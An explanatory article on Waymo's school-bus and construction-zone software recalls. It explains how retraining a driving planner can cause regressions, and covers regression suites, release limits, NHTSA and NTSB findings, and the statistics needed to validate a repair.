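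Waymo also worked with the Austin school district, where most of the known violations happened. According to an official there, Waymo brought two cars to a parking lot for four hours, and the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers. The official described the session as a test of the software, which doesn't show whether Waymo retrained on recordings of those buses. Such recordings would help more if the cars had trouble recognising a stop arm than if they recognised the bus and drove on anyway. The official said another two or three violations happened after the session.

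### Why a repair can break something else

Because the same weights produce all of a planner's behaviour, training on new clips also changes how it drives in unrelated scenes.

Let g_new be the gradient of the planner's loss on the new clips, and g_j the gradient on some unrelated scene j. One training step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_new, so the loss on scene j changes by about:

−η · (g_j · g_new)

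If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the planner also improves on scene j. If they point in opposing directions, the planner gets worse there. For example, training a planner on clips of waiting behind a stopped school bus could, through the same weights, also make it wait behind a parked delivery van.

Teams limit the damage by training on the old clips along with the new ones. This protects common scenes better than rare ones, because training minimises average error. Teams can also penalise the new planner for departing from the old one on scenes that the old one handled well, but a strong penalty makes the planner harder to repair.

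Two training runs on identical data produce planners that fail in somewhat different places, because each run starts from random weights and shuffles the clips. Suppose the released planner fails 200 of 10,000 test scenes and its successor fails 160. The net improvement is 40 scenes, but a scene-by-scene comparison might show that 70 failures disappeared and 30 new ones appeared. Machine-learning researchers call the new failures negative flips.

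To find out whether the new clips caused the 30 new failures, the team can retrain on the old data with a different random seed. If this control run also produces about 25 new failures, the clips probably didn't cause most of the 30. The control run helps with diagnosis, but it doesn't justify releasing the new version, which still has all 30 failures.

### Dataset versions, fixed tests and release limits

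None of this works unless the team can rebuild both planners. Dataset versioning means storing, for each trained planner, the exact list of clips, the version of every label, each clip's training weight, and the code and simulator used. A folder called "school buses, latest" isn't enough to rebuild a planner if somebody has corrected the labels since training.

With exact versions, a team can search for the batch of clips that caused a regression. If a new dataset adds 16 batches, engineers retrain with eight of them, check whether the regression remains, and repeat with the half that causes it. This finds the batch in four rounds if a single batch is responsible and its effect is larger than the variation between runs. If either condition fails, the search can end at the wrong batch.

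A regression suite is a fixed set of scenes that every new version has to pass. Each failure on the road should add at least one scene, along with variations in speed, distance and light, and none of these should be in the training set. The condition for passing matters as much as the scene, because a car with Waymo's fault would pass a test that only required it to stop for the bus but fail one that required it to stay until the stop arm folded in. Waymo has not published which condition its tests used in August 2025.

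The suite also has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If a new version fails one school-bus encounter in 200, a suite with 50 such scenes has a 22% chance of containing at least one failure, and one with 500 has a 92% chance. As with other test data, some of the scenes should stay hidden from the developers, and the team should replace them from time to time.

A limit on degraded scenes stops a release when too many scenes get worse, whatever happens to the average. PAD's results show the need for one, since adding a whole pool of synthetic drives raised DiffusionDrive's average score and lowered its score on 32.2% of scenes. A ban on any degraded scene would block every release, because random variation always makes some scenes worse. A workable set of limits might look like this, with invented numbers:

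| What the team compares with the released version | Limit for the new version |
|---|---|
| Scenes built from past failures on the road | No failures |
| Each group of hazards, such as school buses or pedestrians at night | No worse than repeated training runs would explain |
| Scenes that lose more than 50 points | At most 0.1%, and a person reviews each one |
| All scenes that lose any points | No more than after retraining on unchanged data |

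Delaying a release also carries a risk, because the known fault stays on the road. Waymo began installing its correction six days after its committee approved it. The same update changed other behaviour around school buses, so even Waymo would have trouble telling whether the corrected priority alone caused a later fall in violations.

### Which earlier evidence survives

A new version does not invalidate the whole safety case. How much survives depends on what each piece of evidence was about.

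| Evidence | After the planner changes |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and written requirements | Still valid for the same domain, plus whatever the failure added |
| Label audits and clip counts | Still valid for unchanged clips |
| Checks of the simulator against the road | Valid where the new planner drives much as the old one did |
| Test results | Need rerunning |
| The share of mistakes that the safety layer catches | Needs measuring again, because the new planner makes different mistakes |
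| Proofs about a rule-based checker | Still valid if neither its code nor the assumptions about its inputs have changed |
| Miles on the road | Evidence about the company's process, and weaker evidence about the new version |

Evidence about an unchanged part of the system holds only while the parts that feed it behave as before, which is easy to overlook. Waymo's features for keeping out of the way of buses existed before August 2025, and a reviewer could have pointed to a long record without this fault. Then a different part of the system began to supply different predictions, and the features behaved differently.

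### School-bus incidents after the fix

Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and cited 19 incidents that the district had documented.

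Waymo installed the update over 12 days, so a car in a mid-November incident could have had either version. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, shows what an outsider needs to judge a repair. The agency asked for the exact software version in each incident, the number of stopped school buses each car had ever encountered, the date of every related change since March 2020, and any role remote staff played. It included data in its definition of the system, but none of its 12 questions was specifically about how Waymo trained the software.

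NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. More training data for the planner might make the car ask less often, but the direct repair would be to change the question, the assistant's view of the scene, or how readily the car accepts that answer when its own cameras show flashing lights.

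On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A recall query is an investigation, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

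Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, also reports the claim about citations. That claim is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and an officer acts on it, so having no citations doesn't show that there were no violations.

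The word "most" also has to be read against the length of each period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and NHTSA opened its query about 51 weeks after that date. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate, about 85% of the incidents would fall in the later period, without adjusting for school holidays or fleet growth. A bare majority in the later period could therefore be consistent with a large fall in the rate. NHTSA's statement does establish that the violations continued after a repair that Waymo had tested and called complete. Without the number of encounters and the software version in each incident, outsiders can't tell whether the original fault persisted or other faults produced the same behaviour.

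### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's June 2026 recall over construction zones involved more rounds of repair. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones from the adjacent lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and filed a recall, 26E035. The table compares it with the school-bus recall, using Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the construction zones.

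| | School buses | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,871 |
| Software affected | Releases from 20 August to 5 November 2025 | Everything from March 2022 to May 2026 |
| Cause that Waymo gives | New predictions set off an existing rule | Cars did not recognise the works, or gave priority to avoiding other hazards |
| Repair | Staying stopped takes priority | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed in suspected works, better handling of planned closures |
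| Installed | 5–17 November 2025 | 16–29 June 2026 |
| Afterwards | Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified | 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 |

The dates of the affected software suggest two different problems. The school-bus fault was a regression, which a comparison with the previous version could have exposed. The construction-zone recall covers more than four years of releases, so the older versions probably had the weakness too. A new version that was no worse would have passed a regression test. Only a requirement about construction zones, with its own test scenes, would catch the weakness. Waymo does not say whether a shortage of recorded roadworks contributed to it.

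Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the 11 later incidents caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways, and that Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November Waymo filed another closed-lane recall, this time for all 4,488 of its vehicles, and it was still working on the remedy.

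Keeping cars off freeways is a repair too. The cars no longer encounter freeway roadworks, so the repair needs no evidence about the planner, but the company loses its freeway service. After a recall over flooded roads, Waymo similarly tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software. Such limits are quick to impose and easy to check. They become a problem when a company lifts them because of a repair it has not tested enough.

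Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, which is also what went wrong at the school buses. Waymo has not said that the two faults are related. But a team looking for cases similar to the school bus could search for other situations where a car must keep waiting, such as at officers, crossing guards and level crossings, as well as for other yellow buses.

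### Testing for one failure in 1,000 encounters

Suppose a team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its repaired car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses. The team first has to define a failure. A strict definition would count any encounter in which the car passes the bus or starts moving before the stop arm folds in, even if a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

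By the no-failure formula, about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure are enough. If the team allows for some failures, it needs a longer test, and it has to choose the length in advance:

| Failures in the test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

A car that fails less often than the limit allows can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 3,000 encounters without a failure. A car that fails once in 2,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Even one that fails once in 10,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A team that expects its car to be only slightly better than the limit should plan for a longer test.

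The encounters also have to be independent and varied. Four hours with seven buses in a parking lot could produce hundreds of approaches, but all in the same light, on the same ground and with no other traffic. Three thousand encounters on a fleet's normal routes could still happen at the same few bus stops every morning.

Someone also has to notice the failures. If only one failure in five is reported, a car that fails once in 1,000 encounters leads to one report per 5,000 encounters, and the team needs about 15,000 encounters without a report to reach the same confidence. Reviewing the car's own recording of every encounter shortens the wait and avoids relying on police citations.

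The next update may arrive before the fleet has collected enough encounters to check the last one. If a fleet meets 400 stopped school buses a week (an invented figure), it needs seven and a half weeks to collect 3,000 encounters. A company that changes its software every four weeks would collect only 1,600 with each version, which supports an upper limit of about one failure in 530 encounters. The team can make up the shortfall by running every candidate version through several thousand recorded encounters in simulation before release, but the simulator's errors then affect the result.

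The same arithmetic gives a rule for the weeks after release. If the planner fails once in 1,000 encounters, a fleet with 400 encounters a week will average 0.4 failures a week, and fewer than 1% of weeks will have three or more. Three failures in a week are therefore a good reason to go back to the previous version. If the new version actually fails once in 100 encounters, this rule has a 76% chance of catching the problem in the first week.
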